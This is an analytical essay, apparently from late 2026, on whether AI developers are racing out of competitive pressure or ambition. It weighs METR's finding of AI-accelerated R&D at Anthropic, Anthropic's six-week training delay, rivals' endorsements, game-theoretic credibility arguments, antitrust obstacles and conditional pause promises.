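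OpenAI paused twice, and in November it was still releasing some of the best models in the world. This refutes the claim its defenders sometimes make that even a brief pause would be fatal.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 5 November, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, even as its chief executive called for a slowdown. The figure came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that Anthropic had invited to look at its internal data. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

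A small team spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, on the work. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing figures and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. It was confident that growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

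The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI tends to improve fastest, and METR's own researchers disagreed about some of this evidence.

The report mostly supports what Amodei had said, though critics can easily use it to accuse him of hypocrisy. The first reason his September essay gave for pacing was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. METR compared October 2026 with a year earlier, so much of the acceleration it measured came before the essay. The comparison can't show whether Anthropic slowed down in the six weeks between the essay and the end of the review.

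One obvious way for Anthropic to slow down was to stop using AI to build AI, but it continued. If AI's help accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, the company would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. A developer constrained by competition would also have continued if it thought OpenAI was doing the same, and OpenAI had said in June that automating research was one of its main goals.

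Chan and Huamani report that METR also thought Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

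Being more candid about its speed would not have slowed Anthropic down, so competition is a poor excuse for holding back, unless the company feared that the news would spur its rivals. It gave a similar reason for removing material from METR's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. A developer would want to keep such information secret whether it feared a faster race or wanted to stay ahead.

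### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best answer to Sacks came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next Claude. The run, originally due to start in November, would now start in January at the earliest. Lotz reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. That makes the delay better evidence of motive than either of OpenAI's pauses, because a company that wants only to win has little reason to stop before something goes wrong.

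Anthropic used the time for safety work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had also fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters to prevent the theft of its models. The security work protects Anthropic's trade secrets as well as the public, so a company motivated only by ambition would also have wanted much of it done.

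Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. A delay that set Anthropic back the full six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead over its nearest American rival, or almost a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

The real loss was probably smaller. Anthropic could keep improving and selling its existing models while the next one was delayed, and the postponed run could benefit from whatever its researchers learned in the meantime. Lifland estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which implies that Anthropic gave up very little of its lead.

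Investors did not seem worried either. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, such as reports that Anthropic was about to publish a striking result in cryptography. Still, the shares would hardly have risen so much if investors had expected the delay to cripple the company. AI stocks had fallen in September, when it looked as if the whole industry might slow down. Shareholders may fear a joint slowdown more than a short delay by one company. If so, a company trying to please them would prefer the short delay.

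Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule for new models. After training one that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the rule would apply for about 15% of the year, and its researchers could still use the previous model on those days. Most of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI would continue. The rule is useful mainly as practice for the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require of all developers.

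In a footnote to the same essay, Amodei conceded that a company that isn't in the lead can still pull its rivals upwards, though less powerfully. This softens Anthropic's earlier remark that "you can't do safety from second place". It also makes a longer delay easier to justify, because a company that drops to second place would keep some of its influence. Mowshowitz is more critical of Anthropic. He thinks it is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its example encourages others to do both. If he is right that its idea of adequate safety is still far too low, the safety gains don't justify encouraging others to race to superintelligence.

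### How rivals answered the delay

Altman and Brockman published their own essay later the same day. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models, and limits, which could change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They wanted AI development to preserve "humanity's control over its own future". The proposals would apply to all developers, and most concern systems more capable than today's. OpenAI did not announce a delay to match Anthropic's, although it had already paused twice that year.

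Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced a training delay in 2026. Hassabis and Musk supported the direction of Amodei's essay. Meta's AI chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement and warned about progress that "our society might not be ready for". None of the three men committed his company to a specific act of restraint in these statements.

A lack of announcements is weak evidence that a company hasn't slowed down, since it could do so quietly. A company that is behind, such as xAI or Meta, also has a competitive reason to support pacing. If it wants to win, it gains whenever Anthropic and OpenAI slow down and it doesn't. Its endorsement is therefore even less informative than a leader's.

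By early December, Anthropic's rivals had had only a few days to respond to its delay. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and its rivals could offer to match the delay by then. If they don't, and Anthropic starts the run on schedule, that will be only slight evidence about its motives, because a developer constrained by competition would also stop waiting for rivals that had not joined the delay.

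### Whether the endorsements could lift the constraint

Rivals' endorsements of a slowdown free a developer from competitive pressure only if it believes them. Suppose Anthropic thought in early September that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each had an independent 50% chance of taking care, and that even one rival racing would spoil the arrangement. The chance that all three would take care was then 12.5%. Suppose also that a rival that meant to take care was 1.5 times as likely to endorse the essay as one that meant to race. An endorsement would then raise a rival's chance of taking care to 60%, and endorsements from all three would raise the chance that they would all take care to about 22%.

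In the two-developer game, the constrained developer takes care only when the chance that its rival does too passes 50%. For the chance that all three of its rivals take care to pass 50%, Anthropic would have to think each one about 79% likely to do so. Raising that estimate from 50% to 79% requires evidence nearly four times as likely to come from a careful rival as from a careless one, and a sentence on X is weaker evidence than that. The three endorsements were also not really independent, since they came within nine hours of one another and under the same political pressure.

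On these numbers, a constrained developer would have kept racing after 12 September, just as an ambitious one would. The companies' failure to slow down sharply that autumn is therefore weak evidence against their claim that competition constrains them. What they did to make their promises believable is more informative, because a constrained developer wants to be able to trust its rivals and wants them to trust it.

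Anthropic did the most to open itself to outside evaluators. It had given METR access a month before Amodei's essay, and by the end of November it was working with embedded evaluators. But these evaluators can only inform rivals such as OpenAI about Anthropic. Until those rivals also have embedded evaluators, Anthropic knows no more about them than before.

METR's redacted report also shows how hard verification will be. Details that would convince a rival that a company has slowed down may also help that rival develop AI faster. Evaluators could partly solve this by seeing everything but publishing only a conclusion, such as that no training run above a certain size is in progress. This seems workable if rivals trust the evaluator, since METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk at Anthropic.

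Antitrust law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to train models more slowly could look like such an agreement even if the motive was safety. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The lawmakers' request for a joint framework could not protect the companies from federal law.

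But antitrust law restricts agreements between companies, not decisions that each company makes alone, so it is a better excuse for the lack of a joint speed limit than for the lack of individual restraint. A company that wanted an agreement could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Asking would take little effort and would not slow research, so it is reasonable to expect this of a company that says only the law prevents it from coordinating.

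Competition from China limits how long a joint slowdown could last, but it doesn't prevent one from starting. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. But if Amodei's own estimate of the American lead is right, the leading American companies could all have held back for several weeks without letting Chinese developers overtake them.

For a longer slowdown, Amodei listed possible agreements with China in order of difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Only the speed limit would do much to relieve the pressure to race.

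### Promises to stop if others do

The best-known conditional promise is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits the company to helping a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

By late 2026 the situation described in the clause was no longer remote. METR had found no bottleneck likely to stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating, and Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Altman had also praised important parts of Anthropic's safety plan.

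Yet OpenAI can avoid the clause without breaking it. It judges for itself whether a rival is careful enough, and in a close race it can say that the rival isn't ahead. The promise applies most clearly to a company that has already fallen well behind and would give up little by stopping. OpenAI also made the promise when it was a small non-profit with almost nothing to lose. Its failure to invoke the clause so far is therefore weak evidence that it prefers to win.

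Other conditional statements are weaker still. In an interview in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, so one country's refusal would be enough to release him. Anthropic promises in its policy to match its competitors' precautions, but the promise is suspended if a single competitor is careless. None of the five companies appears to have published a plain promise to pause training if the other four do.

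The absence of a binding conditional promise matters more than the absence of a long unilateral pause. In the two-developer game, a constrained developer whose rival takes care gets 4 by taking care too and 3 by racing. A binding promise to hold back if its rival does would commit it to what it already wants, and it would never have to hold back alone. An ambitious developer in the same position gets 3 by taking care and 4 by racing, so the promise would rule out the outcome it likes best. Few other tests distinguish the two types so well while requiring so little of a constrained developer.

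The companies have a legal excuse for not making the promise. The Federal Trade Commission has treated a public offer to compete less hard, if a rival does the same, as an illegal invitation to collude. It did so in its 2006 case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. A developer could reduce this risk by making its promise to the government instead, or by asking for a law that would put the promise into effect.

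A company may also not want a joint pause. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" describes a constraint, and "undesirable" a preference. He gave reasons for that preference that are unrelated to beating OpenAI, including the diseases AI might cure and his belief that it is possible to build AI safely. On this view, Anthropic would turn down a full pause even if every rival accepted one, and competition explains only why it does not slow down.
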